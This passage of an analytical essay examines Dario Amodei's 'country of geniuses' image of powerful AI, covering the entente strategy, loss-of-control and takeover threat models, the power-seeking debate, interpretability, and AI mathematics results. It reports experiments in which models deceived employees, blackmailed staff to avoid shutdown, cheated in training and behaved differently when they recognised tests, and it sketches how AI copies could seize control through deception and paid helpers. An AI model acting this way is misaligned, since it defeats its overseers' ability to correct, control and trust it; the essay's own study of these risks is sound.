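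Amodei replied that democracies could sell authoritarian countries the products of AI, such as cures, but not the means of making it, such as chips and datacenters. He accepted that this meant giving up some trade, but he thought powerful AI would make growth easy, while political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would remain hard to achieve. He also suggested giving people in authoritarian countries their own AI models to protect them from surveillance, if anyone could find a way to keep governments from blocking the models. He acknowledged that people had once hoped for something similar from social media and that it hadn't worked.

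### What the argument assumes

Across these essays and interviews, the case depends on seven claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon. Amodei considers the recipe so simple that if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast.
2. Whoever has it alone could dominate those who lack it. Bauschard asks in which abilities they would need to lead, by how much and for how long.
3. An authoritarian government would use it to make its rule permanent. China's existing surveillance supports this, but nobody has yet tested whether AI can keep a regime in power indefinitely.
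4. A balance between two such powers would be dangerous, or would leave much of the world under regimes that nobody could remove.
5. Democracies can hold their rivals back, because chips are the scarcest input. Amodei claims only a few years for this, since China will eventually make its own.
6. Democracies would use their lead with restraint. His own ranking shows that he doesn't take this for granted.
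7. The people who build powerful AI can control it. If they can't, it matters much less which country they live in.

### A race that nobody can win

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, rejects the last claim. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a response to Amodei's first essay, he argues that the entente strategy would start a "suicide race". Unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race is one that both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes.

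He argues that humans are closer to building AI that matches them at essentially all mental tasks than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, he says, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to win. He thinks much of what companies call alignment only trains models not to say bad things, without stopping them from wanting those things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expects the strategy to lead to an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother, instead of an eternal 1991. He also points out that supporters of the entente accept that AI could escape human control. They disagree with him mainly because they predict that their own AI won't.

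Tegmark instead proposes developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. More general systems would have to wait until their makers could show quantitatively that they were safe. He compares this to the requirement that a jet engine's chance of failure be below 0.0001% per hour. He argues that the US and China would adopt such standards in their own interest, because neither wants to lose control, and could then press other countries to follow.

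The plan's weak point is that both governments would have to share his view of the danger. A government that believes it can control the AI still sees an ordinary arms race and has strong reason to keep racing. One reader commenting on Tegmark's essay objected that the winning move is to reach an agreement, which is different from refusing to play. Another thought the real dispute was over which danger is greater, loss of control or lasting dictatorship. That reader put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism 50–75% likely if nobody acted to prevent it. The second figure is speculation, but someone who held both beliefs could sensibly accept some risk of losing control to stay ahead of a dictatorship.

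### Whether a lead buys time for care

Amodei answered this kind of objection in January 2026. He conceded that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. But he argued that if all democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. In his view, denying them chips would slow them down, and democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among democracies' own companies.

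This plan is better than racing at full speed, and under it export controls both protect the lead and give democracies time to be cautious. But every month democracies use for safety work reduces the military advantage that the entente strategy needs as its stick. The plan also works only if a few years are enough to learn how to control powerful AI. Tegmark thinks humanity should be willing to wait another couple of decades if necessary, and export controls can't provide that much time.

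Amodei has since moved some way towards the critics. In January 2026 he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and hoped for only a slight moderation. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

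He did not give up the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that his plan doesn't involve halting training. It starts with independent evaluators inside the companies, moves on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with global coordination. Until the last stage, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. The Korea Times reports that he also wanted to keep chip restrictions, although he wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. He was therefore asking China to help with a slowdown that would keep it behind.

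A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This fits Tegmark's prediction that an attempt to dominate would provoke a rival, although Beijing might have refused a gentler proposal too. His hope that self-interest could lead China to set limits also has some support. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi* (2026), a Polish news report, notes that Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control. A speech is weak evidence, though, and in September China's minister of state security claimed that unnamed "hostile forces" were using AI against China and that American models such as Claude were serving as weapons.

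The American government hasn't adopted Amodei's version either. President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why anyone should assume the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

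## The case that it could take control from humans

Some early readers of Amodei's 2024 essay doubted that anyone could control such an AI. In a forum post titled *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, one of them imagined people learning that their whole planet was running in a datacenter and that less intelligent beings decided what everyone worked on. Some people might obey for fear of being deleted, while others might secretly plan to seize the datacenter, perhaps by operating robots in the world outside. The writer asked whether a "continent of PhD-level intelligences" would behave any differently.

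This comparison assumes the copies would have human feelings about captivity, which is the main point in dispute. But it exposes a gap in the 2024 essay, which mostly assumed that the geniuses would do the work people gave them. In the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, another reader complained that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's. Both used "catastrophic" instead, which can describe much smaller disasters. Someone replied that Amodei had raised the danger in written testimony to the US Congress in 2023 and had signed a public statement about it.

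### Systems that nobody can inspect

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), attributed much of the danger to ignorance of how AI models work. An ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote instructions for it. Modern AI systems, as Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah likes to say, "are grown more than they are built". Developers choose a model's general design, data and training method, but its inner workings emerge during training.

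For this reason, developers can't tell from a model's weights whether it tends to deceive people. Asking the model is no more reliable than asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. Amodei thought training could produce an AI that deceives humans and seeks power, but he knew of no solid evidence that this had happened in a realistic setting, only "vague theoretical arguments". Some people find these arguments compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions.

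Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, but researchers have learned to find combinations of neurons that each match a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these in one medium-sized Claude model, although Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the model's behaviour changes, and they have traced some simple chains of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

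In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults. He warned developers against training a model to pass the scan, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

Amodei would bet strongly on having a reliable way to scan AI models for problems within five to ten years. But he thought the country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems worked. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. If the scan took the full five to ten years, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, several years after the country of geniuses might. Even if democracies used a one- or two-year lead over China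 for this work, they would not close that gap.

### Fifty million geniuses appear

Amodei made the danger more vivid in January 2026. Amodei asked readers to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea, and every one of them is far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. They think so fast that they can take ten mental steps for each one that other countries take. The national security adviser of a major state has to assess the situation, and Amodei thinks the adviser should ask five questions:

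1. What are the country's intentions? If it is hostile, could it dominate the world through better weapons, cyberattacks, influence or manufacturing?
2. If its people simply follow instructions, like mercenaries, could terrorists use some of them to cause far more destruction than they could alone?
3. If a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, could that owner dominate everyone else?
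4. If it is peaceful and merely takes part in the world economy, could it still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands?
5. Could the rapid changes that it brings destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee?

Amodei expects a competent adviser to call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". The questions describe five different dangers, some of which are mutually exclusive. A population of perfectly obedient mercenaries would be very useful to terrorists, but it would not rebel. The third question underlies his case for keeping democracies in the lead.

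On the second question, Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Until now, mass killing has required both the will and rare skill. He thinks few people have both, since someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. An AI genius could guide an unskilled person through the work for months, much as technical support staff guide a customer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most disturbed loners lack the patience for such a project, but he considers this weak protection because ideological terrorists have often been very patient.

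The fourth question applies even if nobody intends harm. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, but a country of geniuses would be good at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that a growing economy normally creates. He thinks slow adoption by companies would only delay the job losses. He also fears that ordinary people would lose political influence if the economy no longer needed their labour.

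### Whether it could take over

Amodei's first question is about loss of control, and he divides it into ability and motive. On ability, he points out that the geniuses could split their work among software design, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. If they chose to take over the world, he thinks they would have "a fairly good shot", either by force or by gaining influence. People had good reason to fear that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union would do this, even though their citizens were no cleverer than their opponents.

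He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design and build robots. They might not need machines or robots, because they could pay or manipulate people to act for them, and people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

The reply about paid helpers is more convincing than the one about robots, since a computer can already send money and instructions to a laboratory or a freight company. But paying helpers works only while they don't realise whom they are serving, or don't care. The copies would also depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, and a government that discovered the plot early could cut off the electricity. So the lack of a body wouldn't prevent a takeover, but it would probably force the geniuses to work in secret until they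 had what they needed. Deception is therefore especially important, and developers can't yet reliably detect it.

All of this depends on whether the geniuses would choose to do it. Amodei considers two opposite answers and rejects both.

### A machine that only obeys

Amodei says developers have already seen AI systems deceive people, blackmail them, develop obsessions and cheat by hacking their software environments, all without being asked to. This is his reply to the argument that AI can't turn on people because companies train it to do what people ask. In that argument, AI is like a robot vacuum cleaner. Nobody worries that one will start murdering people, because there is nowhere for the impulse to come from.

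In a footnote, Amodei attributes the first answer to Yann LeCun, who was for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, did argue that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. He later said, as The Decoder reported, that AI would surpass humans in every domain but remain subservient, because the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Orangutans are clever but don't live in hierarchies, and he thinks they lack the drive. Political leaders often have staff smarter than themselves, most of whom don't want the leader's job.

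But LeCun doesn't claim that training today's language models to obey makes them safe. LeCun (2024) called in lecture slides for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that appears to be LeCun's, since it uses his term "objective-driven AI". The reply calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. A better system would have built-in goals and safety limits, and could only pursue those goals within those limits. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the problem to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

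Language models that misbehave are therefore poor evidence against LeCun, who expects such models to be unsafe. His reassurance applies to a different kind of machine, but Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models. If Amodei is right about that, LeCun's view gives people reason to worry.

The different kind of machine may have the same problem. In the forum thread *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a critic of LeCun replies that an AI could try to dominate people without any instinct to do so, because control would help it achieve its objective. The built-in limits would have to rule this out in advance. In another thread, *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, a commenter accepts that nobody profits from building an AI that seizes power and kills everyone, but argues that companies do profit from AI that pursues future results and finds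 unexpected ways to achieve them, because only such a system could found a company or run a research project by itself. The commenter adds that nobody knows how to shape such a system's motives with "surgical precision".

### Whether seeking power is the default

The opposite answer is that sufficiently powerful AI will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and that gaining more resources and control helps with almost all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power, either as a habit or because it works out each time that power would be useful. It then seeks power in the real world too, at people's expense.

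Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known defenders of this kind of pessimism. In their book, they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, notes that their claim is about AI that companies build with "anything remotely like current techniques".

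In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used human appetite to illustrate the problem that "you don't get what you train for." Evolution selected for good nutrition and gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led their ancestors to eat well, but once people had better technology, it led them to invent Oreos and Doritos. An AI that helps people today might likewise be pursuing something that merely coincides with helping them, and once it has more options, it could pursue that goal in ways that don't help them.

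Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, neat theories about how AI will generalise from its training are often wrong. He also says they wrongly assume that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex than that. A model picks up many humanlike personas from the text it first learns from, and later training seems to select among them more than it creates a new goal.

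*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply to the essay, calls this a straw man. It argues that the case doesn't depend on a single-minded AI, because power is useful for almost any goal. Even an AI that cared mainly about being virtuous might conclude that it would be good to become more powerful. The reply describes the complexity of current models as a way of coping with their limitations, and predicts that it will fade as they improve.

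A commenter beneath the reply defends Amodei from the charge, but quotes Yudkowsky's answer to the point about narrow goals. Suppose an AI wants both paperclips and staples, and each extra one is worth less to it than the last. If the value of additional paperclips falls towards zero sooner, the AI will eventually put nearly all its resources into staples. If it has a hundred wants, the one whose value falls most slowly will likewise get almost everything, so from the outside the AI can look much like one with a single want. The commenter concludes that Amodei was wrong to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because the pessimists give arguments for expecting it.

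Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound for an AI that tries to get as much as possible of whatever it wants, but it doesn't show that training produces that kind of AI. In *Where I'm at with AI risk*, a doubter asks why an AI wouldn't learn goals that come with limits, as most people's do. People want to succeed at work, but they don't want to murder anyone to do it, and an AI that killed people in training would presumably receive a massive penalty. A model with the right training might understand that ruling the world would help it finish a piece of software and still have no inclination to try.

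The pessimists can answer that a penalty works only on behaviour the trainers notice, and that competition will favour systems with fewer limits because they will get more done. Neither side has shown what training will produce at the level of Amodei's geniuses. But the pessimists' worry becomes more serious as companies train AI to pursue long-term goals without supervision, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to work alone for days or weeks.

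### Amodei's middle position

Amodei's own argument relies much less on theory. Models already develop many strange, unintended behaviours, for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to handle longer tasks, and some will be destructive. He thinks intelligence, independent action, coherence and poor control are together enough to create an existential danger, and that nobody needs to know in advance exactly how it would happen.

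He still offers several possible stories. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs are expected to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate every other player, or it might develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a human. It could even want power the way some people enjoy being evil masterminds. He compares this to raising children, most of whom learn not to hurt others, while a few grow up to do terrible harm.

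He therefore considers disaster a real risk, but he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. Anthropic tries to reduce the risk by training Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. Amodei's goal for 2026 was a Claude that almost never went against the spirit of the constitution. He was fairly optimistic that good character would carry over to new situations, but he wanted interpretability as a separate check in case it didn't.

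### What the experiments found

Amodei supports his position with three laboratory experiments:

- Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions.
- Researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and leading models from other companies often did the same.
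- Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. They solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, since this would help them to understand the environments.

The third result is the most useful for his argument because a small fault grew into a much wider one in a way that would have been hard to predict, and the fix was just as surprising. The experiment also used Anthropic's real training environments.

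Critics say that such experiments entrap the model by making bad behaviour the logical response. Amodei replies that real training could contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. His reply is a good defence of the experiments on training, but it is less convincing for the blackmail experiment. That experiment was supposed to show what a finished model might do while working for a company, so it matters a great deal whether the situation could really occur.

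Companies also test their models before release, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of these tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's inner workings to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. An unrealistic test can therefore provoke behaviour that would never occur in normal use, or fail to reveal behaviour that would.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, which discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which models graded transcripts. When researchers told the models that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the models gave positive grades to the same transcripts only 3% of the time. The reviewer had doubted that models act on the consequences they expect, but takes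 this as a sign that they do. The result is some evidence for that, but the models appeared to be trying to spare someone from punishment, which is very different from wanting power. Their behavior would still be a problem for anyone who relied on the grades.

In 2025, Amodei wrote that there was no evidence of dangerous behaviour arising naturally, or of a general tendency to deceive people to gain power. The first claim is now out of date, because AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026. Whether models have a general tendency to deceive for power is harder to judge without better ways of looking inside them.

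### Larger than a country

Some critics think Amodei understates the danger by stopping at a country of geniuses. *On the Adolescence of Technology* argues that the geniuses would quickly build much better AI. Readers of Amodei's 2024 essay had made the same complaint. One of them expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed the best human experts in 2027 and whoever was in charge went as fast as possible. Amodei's prediction that physical bottlenecks will slow everything down rules out growth anywhere near this fast.

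One commenter on the reply doubted that the geniuses would rush to build their successors. In the commenter's view, they would be smart enough to see that a much smarter AI might take control from them, so they might pause until they had solved that problem, while still overtaking humans in most other ways. Another commenter thought AI companies would train the geniuses mainly to do research, and that the geniuses would keep doing it despite the danger.

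The critics may be right about where such progress would lead, but a country-sized AI would probably come first, and people who lost control of it would have no say in what came after. The smaller number also has an advantage as a warning, because readers don't have to accept anything beyond Amodei's original definition.

### A hostile state without a history

The comparison with a foreign state is most helpful for thinking about what AI could do. Governments assess what a powerful neighbour could do and prepare for the possibility that it means harm, without waiting for proof of hostile intent. Treating AI the same way requires only that the danger be realistic, so it makes sense even for people who think a takeover is unlikely.

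Comparing the AIs to a country assumes part of what the argument needs to prove about their motives. People fear powerful states because states have often conquered their neighbours, and the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had known ambitions. Amodei's geniuses have no such record, and his six-part definition doesn't give them any ambitions. Asking about the country's intentions presupposes that it has some and that its 50 million inhabitants share them. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien" in their motives.

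The thought experiment also leaves out the companies that build the AI. They will develop it in stages, and can test each model, restrict its access to the outside world or decide not to run 50 million copies. This gives real governments more options than Amodei's adviser, who faces a country that appears suddenly. But governments are worse off in one respect, because they cannot assume that the AI has human motives, as an adviser assessing a human country could.

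## The case that the image misdescribes AI

Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei about what a country of geniuses would do, but they accept that companies could build one. Other critics think the phrase misdescribes AI. Some doubt that today's methods will produce geniuses, and some doubt that many copies of a model have much in common with a country. Others distrust the description because it comes from someone who sells the product.

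### Good students

In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, accepts much of Amodei's account of how science advances, including the claim that one or two discoveries a year drive most progress. But he thinks AI built along current lines would amount to "a country of yes-men on servers", which would not make such discoveries.

Wolf drew on his own career. He had always got top marks at school and could predict what examiners would ask, but when he started a PhD he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and struggled even more to doubt what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly imagine Einstein as a very, very good student. Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything the experts of his day believed, which Wolf calls, in machine learning terms,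 his whole training dataset.

Wolf and Amodei both use the gene editor CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes its late arrival as a sign that more intelligence would have sped up the discovery. Wolf thinks the breakthrough came from asking whether a known bacterial defence could be used for an unrelated purpose. Both could be right about the history, but they disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent system would ask that kind of question, or whether training on known answers makes it less likely to.

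Wolf also objects to how companies measure progress. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath contain very hard questions, but somebody already knows the answers, so even a perfect score would not be evidence against his view. He would rather test whether a model can challenge its own training data or ask a question that opens a new line of research. One way would be to test it on a subject where scientists have just made a discovery that it hasn't seen.

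Some people had told Wolf that AI was already original, citing "move 37", a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. Wolf regards the move as an excellent answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set. In his view, an Einstein would have invented the game, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. He expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't change his mind.

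### What the models have proved

An episode in October 2025 fits Wolf's description. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful but produced no new mathematics.

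A later result on another Erdős problem is much harder for Wolf to dismiss. The problem is to place a given number of dots on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. OpenAI reported that one of its models, which had not been trained specifically for mathematics, had found an infinite family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. The model disproved the prevailing belief, which is close to what Wolf said a yes-man could not do, although Erdős had supplied the question.

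OpenAI followed this in the summer of 2026 with ten results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the AI generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) noted that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs still have value, since human mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, but their reliance on recent work undermines OpenAI's initial claim that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

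On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full solutions to roughly 6% of them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI released only the results it considered significant. Because human mathematicians had not solved these problems, 6% is a much better result than it would be in an exam. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

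Two of the results show how hard it is to judge originality:

- **The Riemann zeta function.** The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in question lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until now, mathematicians could exclude them only from a sliver of the strip, but the model's 199-page proof excludes them from an eighth of its width on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined that someone could prove this without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet the paper's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible.
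- **Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.** This asks whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation built from additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the version for whole numbers in 1970, but they were stuck on fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in a suitable way. The model's proof avoids needing such a definition. It also depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone has confirmed.

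Both proofs get past an obstacle that had stopped experts, which is more than filling gaps between known facts. Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models hadn't produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. If the confirmed results alone are as new as they seem, his claim no longer describes the models well.

His point about questions has held up better, because people had posed these problems before the AI solved them. It applies less to the goals in Amodei's medical forecasts, since doctors already know they want to cure Alzheimer's. But Amodei expects most of the speedup to come from new tools such as CRISPR, which nobody set as a problem in advance.

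### How far anyone can rely on the proofs

Mathematicians can check some of this work with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The computer confirms that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. This is fairly easy for the zeta function, because the statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

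OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The 17 faulty papers are a small share of the 722, but people found them within days, and checking the rest will take much longer.

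Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the result may well be true, but the paper gives a different argument from the one the computer checked. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

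Even a correct proof may be of little use if people can't follow it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Wolf expected AI to produce elegant proofs that weren't revolutionary, but some of its proofs seem to be important and unreadable.

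Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in hundreds of papers. The hypothesis, from 1999, is that certain logic puzzles inevitably take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger. Two of the people who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to help examine the result. They stressed that taking part did not mean they had certified it, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. If the disproof survives, it will be one of the best examples yet of AI overturning something experts took for granted.

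### Research without an answer key

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer, which isn't true of most research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test similar to the one Wolf had proposed. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers about AI, but not the papers themselves, and the findings weren't online for it to look up. The agent had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

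They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the human authors' own. But they gave up on the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

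These agents only partly fit Wolf's description of obedient students. Originality was the highest-scoring criterion for one of their papers and tied for highest for the other. They also disobeyed plain instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write. Their main weakness was poor judgement about whether they had answered the question. When they asked AI reviewers for criticism, the reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. However, they didn't hide bad results, and they dropped attractive claims when later evidence contradicted those claims.

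Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but they haven't yet tested the stronger models they plan to try next. Predictions about AI research can also be too pessimistic. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve.

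For Amodei's forecast, this failure may matter more than the success in mathematics. A virtual biologist would spend much of its time deciding whether a disappointing experiment was due to a bad idea or a bad test. No program can settle that the way Lean checks a proof. An AI that abandons good ideas too early would also struggle to judge which of its millions of copies had found something important.

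### A technology that people put to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on that study, object to the idea that AI resembles a population at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They mean that people and institutions will decide how to use AI, and that its effects will arrive as fast as people can adapt. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet transformed the world.

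The paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products and the adoption of those products by society, each of which has its own timescale. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as a product built on it. Where mistakes are dangerous, the paper argues, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. A country of geniuses would belong to the first stage, so its existence would be weak evidence of how soon hospitals or power companies would let it make decisions.

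They also distinguish capability from power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more human jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it. An AI can be brilliant at chemistry without permission to order chemicals. Companies can audit and monitor it, build in fail-safes, and give it only the access it needs for a task.

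This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings authority. But Amodei's definition already includes the access, and companies have a strong commercial reason to grant it because an assistant that constantly asks for permission saves less work. Access controls can also fail. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that had never given them access.

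The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Its writer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, but for the opposite reason, and wants the West to keep control of AI because it isn't normal technology. The two sides would presumably agree that an AI with no access to anything is fairly harmless, but they disagree about whether controls would still work against a system much cleverer than the people running them.

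### A workforce instead of a country

Unlike the citizens of a real country, the copies run on someone else's hardware, and their owner can switch them off. We can find out how much the word "country" adds to Amodei's arguments by replacing it with "a very large workforce owned by one firm", which leaves the six properties in his definition unchanged.

| Conclusion people draw from the image | Whether it survives the change |
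|---|---|
| Science would go faster | Yes. Researchers don't need to belong to a nation |
| Many people would lose their jobs | Yes, and it is clearer who would receive the income |
| Terrorists could use it to make weapons | Yes, though the firm could refuse to serve them |
| Whoever owns it could seize power | Yes, and the danger is easier to see |
| A democracy that had it would gain a military lead | Only if the government could direct the firm |
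| It might turn against people | Only with separate evidence about how the copies behave |
| Governments should treat it as a foreign power | Mostly not. They can inspect a firm, fine it or close it |

The biggest change from picturing a workforce instead of a new country is that readers ask who employs the AIs, rather than looking for danger in the AIs themselves. Amodei discusses the danger from AI companies but ranks it below the danger from governments. The new wording might lead readers to rank it higher. Private ownership is not reassuring in itself, since the East India Company conquered much of India with its own army.

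Calling the copies a "workforce" instead of a "country" also changes the argument about loss of control. "Country" suggests that they have aims of their own, while "workforce" suggests that they will do as they are told, an assumption that is no better established. Human employees obey partly because they want their wages and fear the law. Copies of a model have no wages to lose, so their obedience depends on their training.

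Being able to switch the copies off also helps less than it seems to. The owner has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to lose the work the copies were doing. If they were running hospitals and payment systems, turning them off could itself be a disaster. The owner also can't switch off copies that a thief is running from stolen weights.

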